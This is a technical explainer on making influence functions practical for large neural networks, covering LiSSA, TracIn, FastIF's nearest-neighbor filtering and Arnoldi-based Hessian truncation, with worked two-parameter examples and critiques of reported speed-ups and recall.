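# Making influence functions fast enough for large models: FastIF and Arnoldi iteration

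## What does an influence function measure, and why was it too slow for large models?

Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s for problems that are tiny by today's standards. For example, a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg used 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the technique to modern machine learning, including neural networks.

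When a trained classifier gives a wrong answer, its developers want a short list of training examples to inspect. They want the same when they suspect that some training labels are wrong, as labels from crowd workers often are. The direct way to get this list is to retrain the model without each training example in turn and see what changes. For a dataset of 390,000 examples, that takes 390,000 training runs. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the already trained model.

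### The formula

A model has p adjustable parameters and a loss that measures how badly it does on an example. The gradient of the loss on an example x, written g_x, is a list of p numbers giving the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H is a p-by-p table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature of that loss, which is how its gradient changes as the parameters change. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The larger the eigenvalue, the more steeply the loss climbs on both sides of the minimum along that direction.

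The derivation takes three steps. Training has brought the parameters to a minimum, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give example x a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss must again be zero. To first order, this condition is

HΔ + ε g_x = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_x.

The loss on another example z then changes by the dot product of g_z with Δ, which is −ε g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_x. The influence of x on z is this expression without the factor −ε:

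I(x, z) = g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_x

Removing x from a training set of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that the loss on z will rise by about I(x, z)/n.

Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Here, a positive score means that training on x helps by lowering the loss at z. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) use this sign in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, which introduced the Arnoldi approach, as do Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence*, a recent test on language models. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they define influence as the change in loss when x gains weight. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) follow them in *FASTIF*, so a positive score there means that x is harmful.

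A two-parameter example shows what the inverse Hessian does. Let H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and let both gradients be (1, 0). Then H⁻¹ g_x = (2/3, −1/3), and the influence is 2/3. H has eigenvalue 3 along the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). The gradient (1, 0) has equal components along both, but the inverse divides each contribution by its eigenvalue, so the steep direction adds 1/6 to the score and the flat one adds 1/2. Koh and Liang explain this as resistance from the rest of the training data, which lets x move the parameters only a little where the loss is steep but a long way where it is flat.

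Influence functions assume that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, at least near that point, so that every eigenvalue of H is positive. H has no inverse if an eigenvalue is zero, and a negative eigenvalue means that the parameters are not at a minimum. The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue before H is inverted. Koh and Liang tried this on a convolutional network that had not converged, and the predicted changes in loss still correlated at 0.86 with the changes they measured by removing examples and training further. However, that network had only 2,616 parameters, and Sindlinger and colleagues write that neural networks usually violate the assumptions.

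### Two jobs with different costs

The first use of the formula is to explain one prediction. Here z stays fixed and x runs over the training set, so one can compute the vector H⁻¹ g_z once, store it, and take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. This requires one inverse-Hessian product and n gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the ability to work in this order as one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

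Screening a whole dataset for bad examples involves no single prediction to explain, so the usual score is self-influence, I(x, x), which estimates how much the loss on x would rise if x had not been in the training set. The model would do well on an ordinary example even without training on it, because the dataset contains many similar ones. The rest of the data gives little help with a mislabeled example, so the model can fit it only by training on it. High self-influence therefore suggests an outlier or a labeling error, but it does not distinguish a mistake from a rare but correct example.

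Koh and Liang tested the idea on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, fitted a logistic regression, and simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence. Checking in this order uncovered the flipped labels sooner than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much sooner than checking at random.

In self-influence, both gradients belong to x, so each example needs its own inverse-Hessian product instead of one stored vector shared across the dataset. This is practical for a bag-of-words spam filter. For a larger but still moderate-sized model, with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples, Guo and colleagues report that explaining a single prediction took more than two hours and that one inverse-Hessian product usually took minutes. At one minute per product, computing self-influence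 for every example would take about 270 days on the same hardware.

### Hessian-vector products and LiSSA

The most direct way to compute H⁻¹ g_z is to build the full matrix H and invert it. For a model with p = 14.7 million parameters, H has about 216 trillion entries, which would take up more than 860 terabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert H grows with the cube of p.

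The calculation is possible because one can multiply a vector by H without constructing H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute this product exactly with about as much computation as one gradient takes. In the two-parameter example, the product of H with (1, 0) is (2, 1).

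The remaining task is to get from products with H to a product with its inverse. Koh and Liang borrowed a procedure for this from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who had built it to train convex models such as logistic regression and named it LiSSA. It rests on the geometric series: for a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² and so on, and the same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues lie in that range. To apply the series to a vector v, start with r₀ = v and repeat

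r_j = v + r_{j−1} − αH r_{j−1}

where α is a scaling factor that shrinks H until the series converges. After enough steps, αr_j settles at H⁻¹v. Each step costs one Hessian-vector product.

The two-parameter example shows why the scaling matters. Without it (α = 1), each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 minus the eigenvalue. For the eigenvalue of 3 that factor is −2, so the error doubles and changes sign at every step. The estimates of the influence are 1, 0, 2, −2, 6 and −10, but the correct value is 2/3. Dividing H by 4 changes the factors to 1/4 and 3/4. The estimate then starts at 0.25, rises to 0.375 and 0.453, and comes within one percent of 2/3 after 15 steps.

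Almost all of those 15 steps are needed for the flat direction. After two steps, the steep direction's contribution has reached 98% of its final value, while the flat direction's has reached only 58%. In a real network the gap between the steepest and flattest directions is far wider. If the smaller eigenvalue in the example were 0.001 instead of 1, more than a third of the error along its eigenvector would remain after 4,000 steps. This is why LiSSA often needs thousands of steps on neural networks, as Grosse and colleagues note, and why stopping early systematically gives the flat directions too little weight. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that these low-curvature directions are essential to good influence estimates. They also reduced the number of steps to hundreds by first evening out the curvature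 with an approximation of the Hessian that takes little compute.

A full pass over the training data at every step would be far too slow, so LiSSA estimates H at each step from a random batch of examples. Besides the scaling, the user has to choose the batch size, the number of steps, and the number of independent runs to average, which reduces the noise from sampling. Koh and Liang got accurate results for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, using 10 runs of 5,000 steps with one image per step. Memory is also a problem for large models. Each vector in the recursion has as many entries as the model has parameters, and Schioppa and colleagues write that this forces the batch down to a single example, which makes each estimate of H poor.

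For years there was little guidance on these settings, and a bad choice could give a wrong answer with no clear warning. Klochkov and Liu (2024) later showed in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* how to set them from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues), both of which can be estimated from Hessian-vector products. The largest eigenvalue plus the damping determines the scaling. The ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue gives a minimum batch size. With smaller batches, LiSSA may fail to converge even with the right scaling, because the loss on a small batch can curve much more sharply than the average loss. The scaling and the damping then determine the number of steps. Their recipe gives 150 steps with batches of at least 100 images for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters,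 and 2,000 steps with batches of at least 200 tokens for the language model Mistral 7B.

These figures apply to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a common substitute for H that has no negative eigenvalues, and they assume a damping constant of 5. Damping that heavy treats every direction with curvature well below 5 as about equally flat, which helps keep the step counts low. The recipe removes the trial and error, but each vector still requires hundreds or thousands of Hessian-vector products, and for self-influence there is one vector per training example.

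### TracIn, the cheap rival

One response to this cost is to drop the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did so with a method called TracIn, which starts from a different question. Instead of asking what would happen without x, it adds up how much the loss on z fell each time training used x. A gradient step on x with step size η moves the parameters by −η g_x, which lowers the loss on z by about η times the dot product of g_x and g_z. Replaying every step of training is impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers commonly save during training:

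TracIn(x, z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g_x(θᵢ) · g_z(θᵢ)

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size around that time. Schioppa and colleagues use a simpler form, a plain average over the checkpoints.

TracIn saves the most computation on self-influence, which it calculates as a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. Screening 390,000 examples with five checkpoints takes about two million gradients. LiSSA with 1,000 steps per example would need 390 million Hessian-vector products, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. TracIn also does not require the model to have converged, and it handles duplicates better. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, so a method that estimates the effect of deletion assigns both copies little influence, whereas TracIn measures each copy's influence from the training steps that used it.

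The drawback is that TracIn ignores curvature. In the two-parameter example, suppose g_z = (1, 0) as before, but g_x = (0, 1). The gradients are perpendicular, so a single checkpoint adds nothing to the TracIn score. The influence function, however, gives −1/3, which indicates that x is harmful to z.

Garima and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, after changing 10% of the labels. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. But they had to limit influence functions to the network's last layer, because the Hessian of the whole model took too much computation, and they ran TracIn on that layer as well. The result is therefore little evidence of how well influence functions would work on a full network of that size, where nobody could readily compute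 them.

TracIn needs more compute for each checkpoint it uses, and someone who downloads a published model usually gets only the last checkpoint, as Schioppa and colleagues point out. With only that checkpoint, TracIn compares gradients from the end of training, when the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that using one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step calculation better than using the final one.

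## How did FastIF speed up the search for the examples behind one prediction?

FastIF makes three changes to the standard calculation, all aimed at explaining one prediction at a time. Guo and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI, which has about 390,000 pairs of sentences for training. The task is to determine whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and froze most of its layers, leaving 14.7 million trainable parameters.

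Leaving the frozen layers out of the formula loses nothing if they also stayed fixed while the model learned the task, because no training example could have changed them. If all the layers were trained, the same shortcut could miss much of the influence. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models is spread evenly across the layers on average, and that the middle layers hold the more abstract patterns.

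### Scoring only the nearest neighbors

To explain a prediction on one example, called the query, the standard method spends most of its time computing the gradients of all the training examples. But users want only the few most influential examples, and Guo and colleagues guessed that many of these are close to the query.

FastIF begins with a nearest-neighbor search. The final layer of the network turns each input into a list of a few hundred numbers, its features, and inputs that the network treats alike get similar features. The search measures the straight-line distance between the query's features and those of each training example, and keeps the k closest. Guo and colleagues mostly set k to 1,000 or 10,000. FastIF then computes influence scores only for these neighbors. The search is very fast because comparing short lists takes far less work than computing gradients with 14.7 million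 entries.

### Running LiSSA with one example per step

With so few gradients left to compute, LiSSA becomes the slow part. It is usually run once, with the largest batch that fits in the GPU's memory. Guo and colleagues instead used a single random training example at each step, ran 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and averaged up to four independent runs. A step on one example takes little compute but is noisy. Averaging four runs cuts the variance to a quarter, which halves the typical error.

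FastIF first measured time and error on eight queries, using batches of 1 to 128 examples, 700 to 1,300 steps, and one or four runs. Larger batches and more steps reduced the error but took longer, and averaging more runs made up for the noise of small batches. Error here meant the distance from the result of the setting that used the most computation. The test therefore shows that settings using less computation come close to that result, but not that the result was right.

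Klochkov and Liu later worked out minimum batch sizes for LiSSA, and their results are a reason to be cautious about batches of one. The minimum varied widely between models and was as low as 5 images for the classifier ResNet-50. With the right scaling, the average over very many LiSSA runs approaches the correct answer at any batch size, but averaging four runs may not be enough. Klochkov and Liu did not measure BERT, so it is unclear from their figures whether one sentence pair per step is enough on MultiNLI.

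### Using several GPUs

Guo and colleagues gained almost no speed by splitting each LiSSA step across several GPUs, because the GPUs spent so much time exchanging long vectors. They instead ran LiSSA independently on each GPU, averaged the results once, and then had each GPU score its own share of the neighbors.

The table gives the time to explain one prediction, averaged over ten queries. The original method, which scores every training example on one GPU, took at least two hours.

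| Version | GPUs | Time with k = 10,000 | Time with k = 1,000 | Speed-up with k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors, original LiSSA settings | 1 | 14.72 min | 10.93 min | about 11 times |
| Nearest neighbors, faster LiSSA settings | 1 | 6.61 min | 3.13 min | about 38 times |
| The same, spread over GPUs | 4 | 2.36 min | 1.46 min | about 82 times |

Guo and colleagues report a speed-up of about 80 times, but this compares FastIF on four GPUs with the original search on one. On equal hardware, FastIF is about 38 times faster. This is the fairer measure of the method, since the original search through the training set would also be easy to divide among four GPUs. Both ratios could be somewhat higher, because they assume the original search took two hours, which is only a lower bound.

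The two time columns also show that LiSSA takes most of the time when only 1,000 neighbors are scored. With the original LiSSA settings, scoring 9,000 more neighbors adds 3.79 minutes, or about 0.025 seconds per example. At that rate, scoring all 390,000 examples would take about 2.7 hours, which fits the reported "at least two hours". Scoring 1,000 neighbors takes less than half a minute, so LiSSA must take about 10.5 of the 10.93 minutes. The faster settings reduce LiSSA's time to about 2.7 minutes, which is still most of the total, so reducing k below 1,000 would save little.

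### What the neighbor search misses

Guo and colleagues report that the fast scores correlate at more than 95% with those of the full method. For 20 queries and k = 1,000, the correlation between the scores was 99.8%, and two measures of agreement in ranking gave 99.5% and 96.9%. Guo and colleagues do not state which training examples they compared, but FastIF scores only the k neighbors, so the comparison cannot include any others. The correlation therefore tests the LiSSA settings and cannot show whether the neighbor search left out influential examples.

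In a separate test, Guo and colleagues measured how many influential examples the search misses. For 100 queries, they ran influence functions on the whole training set, listed the most influential examples, and calculated the recall, which is the share of those examples that were among the k nearest neighbors. Recall was close to 60% with k = 50,000 and 20% with k = 5,000. Choosing examples at random would give about 15% and 1.5%, so the nearest neighbors are more likely than random examples to be influential. However, the fastest version of FastIF keeps only 1,000 neighbors. These are all among the nearest 5,000, so its recall cannot be higher than about 20%.

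The correlation can be high even when recall is low. For example, the search might return 1,000 neighbors that include only 20 of the 100 most influential examples. If the faster LiSSA gives all 1,000 neighbors the same scores as the full method, the correlation is perfect, even though 80 of the top 100 examples never received a score.

When the model's prediction was wrong, the search also tended to find a smaller share of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones. This is a drawback for debugging, because people debugging a model are usually looking for the harmful examples. Guo and colleagues suggest that wrong predictions tend to have a few very helpful examples and many moderately harmful ones.

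Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in larger language models when the filter compares words instead of network features. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, they ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts, once with influence functions and once with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. For OLMo2-1B, the 1,000 most similar documents contained 28% of the 100 most influential ones, compared with 1% for a random choice. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt. They still recommend filtering by similarity and then ranking by influence, as a good compromise between computation and accuracy.

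Grosse and colleagues used a word-based filter of this kind to choose 10,000 candidate texts per query, and warned that it "significantly biases the results". The filter hides cases where a model generalizes between texts that share an idea but few words. And if two queries have different influential texts, the cause may be the filter rather than the model. FastIF's features come from the network itself, so they may capture some similarities of meaning that word counts miss, but its filter could also cause such differences between queries.

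Training the features to find influential examples can raise recall. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trains a small model to reproduce the rankings of a slower attribution method, so that a quick search returns influential images and not just similar-looking ones. This training took about six GPU-hours for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Retraining and error correction

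How much the missing examples matter depends on how the results are used. Guo and colleagues checked the scores by retraining the model without the 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest for a query. If the rankings are right, removing helpful examples should raise the loss on the query, and removing harmful ones should lower it. Overall, the loss changed in this way, and it changed more when more examples were removed. FastIF and the full method produced similar changes, and both generally did better than random removal. The check covered only ten queries, but it shows that a set of influential neighbors can affect the loss about as much as the top of the full ranking, even if the two sets share few examples.

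It also did not include the simplest alternative, removing the nearest neighbors without computing influence scores. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) reports this comparison for 500 test examples. Retraining without the nearest neighbors had almost the same effect as retraining without the most influential examples. However, the search for influential examples covered only 1,000 sampled training examples, which may have put influence functions at a disadvantage. The result therefore does not establish how much influence scores add to a plain neighbor search.

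The greater speed made larger experiments practical. In one, Guo and colleagues mapped the training examples behind 400 wrong predictions. At two hours each, this would have taken 33 days, but at 1.46 minutes each it takes less than ten hours. A quarter of the predictions came from the "lexical overlap" part of HANS, a test set that exposes models that rely on shortcuts. In this part, the second sentence of each pair uses only words from the first, and a model that takes the shortcut assumes that the first sentence implies the second. Only 5% of the links from training examples to these HANS predictions were helpful, but on average they were about 25 times as strong as the harmful ones.

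This suggested a way to correct errors by training further on the helpful examples. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw ten "anchor" examples from a small part of HANS set aside for this purpose.
2. Use FastIF to find ten MultiNLI training examples that are helpful for the anchors.
3. Update the model with one gradient step on those ten examples.

After ten rounds, accuracy on HANS had risen by more than 5.8 percentage points on average. This gain was about 2.5 points larger than the gain from training directly on the anchors, which is the natural comparison because the method needs their labels anyway. So MultiNLI already contained examples that could correct some of the model's errors. Low recall does little harm here because the method needs only some good examples, not the complete list.

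The gains were uneven. On the lexical-overlap part, the loss improved but accuracy did not. On Amazon-WILDS, a set of product reviews, training on helpful examples made little difference. Training on the anchors did not help either, and Guo and colleagues suspect the anchors did not represent the test data well enough.

### Why FastIF does not suit screening a whole dataset

The neighbor search saves no time in screening for wrong labels by self-influence, because each example is scored only against itself. FastIF's faster LiSSA still takes about 1.5 minutes per example on four GPUs, so screening MultiNLI would take more than a year.

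Storing results only moves this work to an earlier step, as Schioppa and colleagues point out. The influence formula is symmetric, so one could compute H⁻¹g_x once for every training example x and reuse it for all later queries. For the MultiNLI model, building the store would again take 390,000 LiSSA calculations, and the results would fill about 23 terabytes at four bytes per number.

Schioppa and colleagues also object to searching only part of the training data when explaining single predictions. They warn that this can introduce bias and lead people to blame the wrong examples for a model's failure, and FastIF's own recall figures support the concern. They do accept that FastIF's neighbor search can be combined with their Arnoldi method, which replaces the repeated LiSSA runs with a calculation done once per model. The combination should save more time than the neighbor search alone,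 since LiSSA takes about 2.7 of the 3.13 minutes that FastIF needs on one GPU. But it would still miss every influential example outside the k neighbors.

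## How does Arnoldi iteration avoid inverting the Hessian for every example?

LiSSA starts from scratch for every example, although the Hessian is the same each time. Schioppa and colleagues instead compute a small approximation of the Hessian once and reuse it for every example. The approximation consists of the Hessian's dominant eigenvectors and their eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are the directions in which the curvature is largest in absolute value.

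Eigenvectors make the inversion easy, because the inverse only divides by the eigenvalue along each one. H is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the influence becomes a sum with one term per direction:

I(x, z) = Σᵢ (g_x · eᵢ)(g_z · eᵢ) / λᵢ

The full sum has as many terms as the model has parameters. Schioppa and colleagues keep only the 10 to 100 terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

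### The algorithm

Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951, finds these eigenvectors without ever building H:

1. Draw a random vector with one entry per parameter and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply the newest vector by H, using one Hessian-vector product on a batch of 512 training examples.
3. Take the dot product of the result with each earlier vector, record these numbers in a table A, and subtract the overlaps. What remains is at right angles to all the earlier vectors. Record its length in A too, and scale it to length 1.
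4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 200 multiplications. A is now a 200-by-200 table that describes how H acts on combinations of the first 200 vectors.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A, which is easy at this size. Keep the 10 to 100 with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Each eigenvector of A gives the proportions in which to mix the 200 long vectors into an approximate eigenvector of H.
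6. To score x and z, project both gradients onto the kept eigenvectors, divide one set of projections by the eigenvalues, and take the dot product.

Only step 6 depends on the examples. The other steps run once per model.

In the two-parameter example, H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the iteration starts from (1, 0). Multiplying this vector by H gives (2, 1), which overlaps with (1, 0) by 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). Multiplying (0, 1) by H gives (1, 2), which overlaps with the two vectors by 1 and 2, so nothing remains after subtraction. The table A is therefore [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Because A equals H here, the influence is exactly 2/3, but the method saves no computation. For a model with 300 million parameters, A still has only 200 rows.

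The start vector is random because an unlucky choice can miss an eigenvector. If the procedure starts from (1, 1), the first multiplication gives (3, 3), which points the same way. Nothing remains after the subtraction, so the procedure stops without finding the eigenvalue 1. A random vector almost always has some component along every eigenvector.

Step 6 needs only the projection of g_x onto e, a single number that gives the rate at which the loss on x changes as the parameters move along e. Forward-mode differentiation computes this number in one pass through the network, without computing g_x, by carrying the rate of change along with each intermediate result. For a batch of 512 examples and a model with 300 million parameters, storing a separate gradient for each example would take more than 600 gigabytes, while forward mode produces only 512 numbers per direction.

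The projections also take little space to store. With ten directions, those for all 390,000 MultiNLI examples would fill about 16 megabytes, compared with 23 terabytes for every inverse-Hessian product. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) builds on this by clustering similar short lists, computed from a 200-dimensional Arnoldi subspace, to find groups of related errors.

### Why repeated multiplication finds the steep directions

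Each multiplication by H stretches a vector most along the steepest directions. After ten multiplications, the part of (1, 0) that lies along (1, 1) has grown by a factor of 59,049, while the part along (1, −1) has not grown. The final vector alone would give only the steepest direction, but Arnoldi iteration finds many because it uses the whole sequence v, Hv, H²v and so on. The set of all combinations of these vectors is called a Krylov subspace. The raw vectors soon become almost parallel, so step 3 keeps only the part of each new vector that doesn't overlap with the earlier ones.

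LiSSA also combines v, Hv, H²v and so on, but its v is the gradient of one example, so it has to build a new sequence for each example. Arnoldi iteration starts from a random vector and extracts properties of H, which are the same for all examples.

Another advantage of a Krylov subspace is that multiplying its vectors by H mostly keeps them inside it. Multiplying H²v by H, for example, gives H³v, which is already in the subspace, and only the last vector in the sequence can produce something new. Multiplying a vector in a random subspace by H gives one that lies mostly outside it, so a small table built from random directions approximates H poorly. On average, 200 random directions capture only 200/p of the squared length of any given eigenvector, which is about 7% for a network with 3,000 parameters and less than a millionth for one with 300 million. Schioppa and colleagues found that random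 projection needed considerably more directions than Arnoldi iteration to recover the largest eigenvalues of a 3,000-parameter network, where they could compute the true values.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that the method is also called Lanczos iteration when the matrix is symmetric. In that case, each new vector would overlap only with the previous two if the arithmetic were exact. Subtracting all the overlaps, as in step 3, guards against rounding errors and the small differences between the Hessians of different batches. Those differences seem to matter little. When Schioppa and colleagues repeated the calculation on an 800,000-parameter network using the full training set at every step, the scores found wrong labels almost exactly as well as before.

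### Setup time and memory

The setup needs 200 Hessian-vector products on 512 examples each, or about 100,000 single-example products. LiSSA, with 1,000 single-example steps per training example, would use that many products on about 100 training examples. Screening all of MultiNLI with ten directions would take the setup plus 3.9 million forward-mode passes, while LiSSA would take 390 million products.

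On a small dataset, Arnoldi iteration spends most of its time on setup. For the 800,000-parameter network, trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits, setup took 353 seconds. Scoring every training image then took 0.2 seconds with ten directions and 1.9 seconds with 100. LiSSA took 4,900 seconds with only ten steps per image. Including setup, Arnoldi is about 14 times faster on this dataset. This advantage grows with the number of examples, because the setup time stays the same. Schioppa and colleagues describe LiSSA as about 10,000 times slower because they compare scoring times alone.

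The setup time rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On a 4-core TPUv2 (an early Google chip for machine learning), setup took 139 minutes for a translation model and 15 hours, or about four and a half minutes per step, for ViT-L32, an image classifier with 300 million parameters.

Memory is the tighter limit, because step 3 compares each new vector with all the earlier ones. For 300 million parameters, 200 vectors take up about 240 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Schioppa and colleagues therefore moved each vector from the chip to the host computer's main memory. After step 5, the ten kept eigenvectors need only 12 gigabytes. The researchers also suggested, but did not try, running the method in several shorter rounds, each starting from the best eigenvector found so far.

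A language model with 7 billion parameters would need 5.6 terabytes for the same 200 vectors. For GPT-2 Large, with 770 million parameters, a Krylov subspace of 1,000 dimensions would take 3 terabytes. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) proposes sketching, which compresses each long vector into a much shorter one by a random projection that roughly preserves lengths. The usual way to save memory is to compute influence on only a few layers, but Schioppa found that this distorts the scores substantially.

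### What a score loses when flat directions are missing

Keeping only the eigenvalue 3 in the two-parameter example cuts the influence by three quarters, from 2/3 to 1/6. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out the oddity that the method keeps the directions that get the least weight in the inverse, since the largest eigenvalues of H become the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse.

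How much a score shrinks depends on the direction of the example's gradient, so the ranking can change. Suppose one training example has a gradient of length 2 along (1, 1) and another has one of length 1.5 along (1, −1). The table shows their self-influence.

| Gradient | Full Hessian | Only the eigenvalue 3 kept | No Hessian (squared length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 2 along (1, 1) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
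| Length 1.5 along (1, −1) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

With the full Hessian, the example in the second row is the more suspicious of the two. Truncation reduces its score to zero, so it would come last in any search for wrong labels. Ignoring the Hessian altogether also reverses the order, but leaves the second example with a substantial score.

Negative eigenvalues also cause a problem, because they subtract from self-influence instead of adding to it. The method can keep large negative ones because it selects eigenvalues by absolute value. Among the 100 largest eigenvalues of a fine-tuned ViT-L32, negative ones made up 7% of the total size. Schioppa and colleagues used only the positive ones for that model.

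### The case for dropping them

Schioppa and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for truncation. One concerns noise. Batches give only an estimate of the Hessian, H + δH, where δH is a random error that averages to zero. Let y = H⁻¹g be the correct product for a gradient g. Solving with the noisy Hessian gives an error along the eigenvector e of approximately

−(e · δH y) / λ

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the variance of this error grows as 1/λ² (their Lemma 2), so halving the eigenvalue quadruples the variance. *Arnoldi-based Sampling for High-dimensional Optimization using Imperfect Data* (2015) offers some support from another field. In that work, noise had little effect on the dominant eigenvalues, but relative errors in small eigenvalues could strongly affect the optimization.

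However, the correct value also grows as the eigenvalue shrinks. The component of y along e is (g · e)/λ, so λ cancels in the relative error, leaving the ratio of the noise term e · δH y to g · e. Dropping the direction produces a 100% error along it, so dropping it helps only if the noise term is typically larger than g · e. The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful, because if a direction is flat for nearly every example, its curvature will not vary much between batches.

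The influence formula is only a first-order approximation, and it fails when an eigenvalue is so close to zero that noise could change its sign. Errors can then be enormous, which is a good reason to drop directions with such eigenvalues. But the method keeps only the top 10 to 100 directions, so it also drops others whose curvature is well above the noise.

The other argument (Lemma 1) uses the function that the parameter shift minimizes. For a training set of n examples, this is

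Q(θ) = ½ θᵀHθ − (1/n) g_xᵀθ

and its minimum, H⁻¹g_x/n, is the estimated shift when x is removed. Schioppa and colleagues show that dropping directions changes the curvature term of Q by at most half the largest dropped eigenvalue times the squared length of θ. They also show that an error of size ε along an eigenvector raises Q by ε²λ/2. When λ is small, even a large error hardly changes Q.

This bounds the error in Q, but the influence score is the dot product of g_z with the shift, which counts an error along a flat direction in full. Truncation also does not make an error of fixed size. It sets the shift along e to zero when it should be (g_x · e)/(nλ), and using this as ε gives a cost of

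(g_x · e)² / (2n²λ)

For a given g_x · e, the error from dropping a direction grows as λ falls. With the gradient (1, 0) in the two-parameter example, the error is 1/(4n²) for dropping the flat direction and 1/(12n²) for dropping the steep one, so even by this measure it is better to keep the flat direction.

Both arguments therefore also require gradients to be small in the flat directions. For Q, the squared projection (g_x · e)² must shrink faster than λ. Schioppa and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), who observed that gradient updates during training tend to line up with the dominant eigenvectors. But an update averages over many examples, and a single mislabeled example may have an unusual gradient. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends, because Schioppa later found that the Hessians of pre-trained language models contrast with conjectures from smaller networks,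 including the idea that training stays within a small subspace.

The condition fails in a standard case, when H equals the average outer product of the gradients (the average of g gᵀ). This equality holds for a model that has learned the true probabilities of its data. The average of (g · e)² is then exactly λ, so each direction with any curvature adds λ/λ = 1 to the average self-influence, however flat it is. Ten directions contribute 10 in total, even if there are thousands or millions of others. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, use the same sum as a measure of a problem's effective dimension, and in this case it equals the number of parameters. Real networks satisfy the equality only loosely, so the result is a reference point and not a measurement of what truncation loses in them.

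Fisher and colleagues also analyzed the truncation for convex models. Their error bound multiplies the sum of the dropped eigenvalues by the squared length of the true influence vector H⁻¹g. The method compares well with other solvers when the eigenvalues fall exponentially, but it needs more computation than they do to reach high accuracy when the eigenvalues fall more slowly, as a power of their rank.

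Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, later defended truncation as a way to deal with a Hessian that cannot be usefully inverted. Most eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian lie near zero and some are negative, so damping works reliably only if it is larger than the magnitude of the most negative one. In their ResNet image classifier, that eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization was around 0.0001. Dropping a direction holds the parameters fixed along it, which avoids dividing by its eigenvalue. This is sensible where the curvature is zero, because the influence formula is undefined there. Where the curvature is small but nonzero, dropping the direction changes what is being estimated, because the score then describes a model that can adjust only along its most sharply curved directions.

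### Tests on small networks

The 3,000-parameter network also allowed a comparison with the exact Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST and gave random labels to 20% of the images. They trained the network on this data for 500,000 steps, with a penalty on large parameters, so that it would meet the assumptions of influence functions. Then they ranked the images by self-influence and checked how well each ranking put the mislabeled images first.

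The ranking improved steadily as they kept more eigenvectors, and with enough of them it beat the ranking from the exact Hessian. They suggest that eigenvalues close to zero distort the exact inverse. Sampling noise cannot explain the better ranking, because the exact Hessian has none. The steady improvement suggests that directions with smaller eigenvalues also carried useful information, at least up to a point. The result supports using truncation to find wrong labels, but it does not show that truncated scores estimate influence more accurately, since truncation only approximates the scores that the exact Hessian gives.

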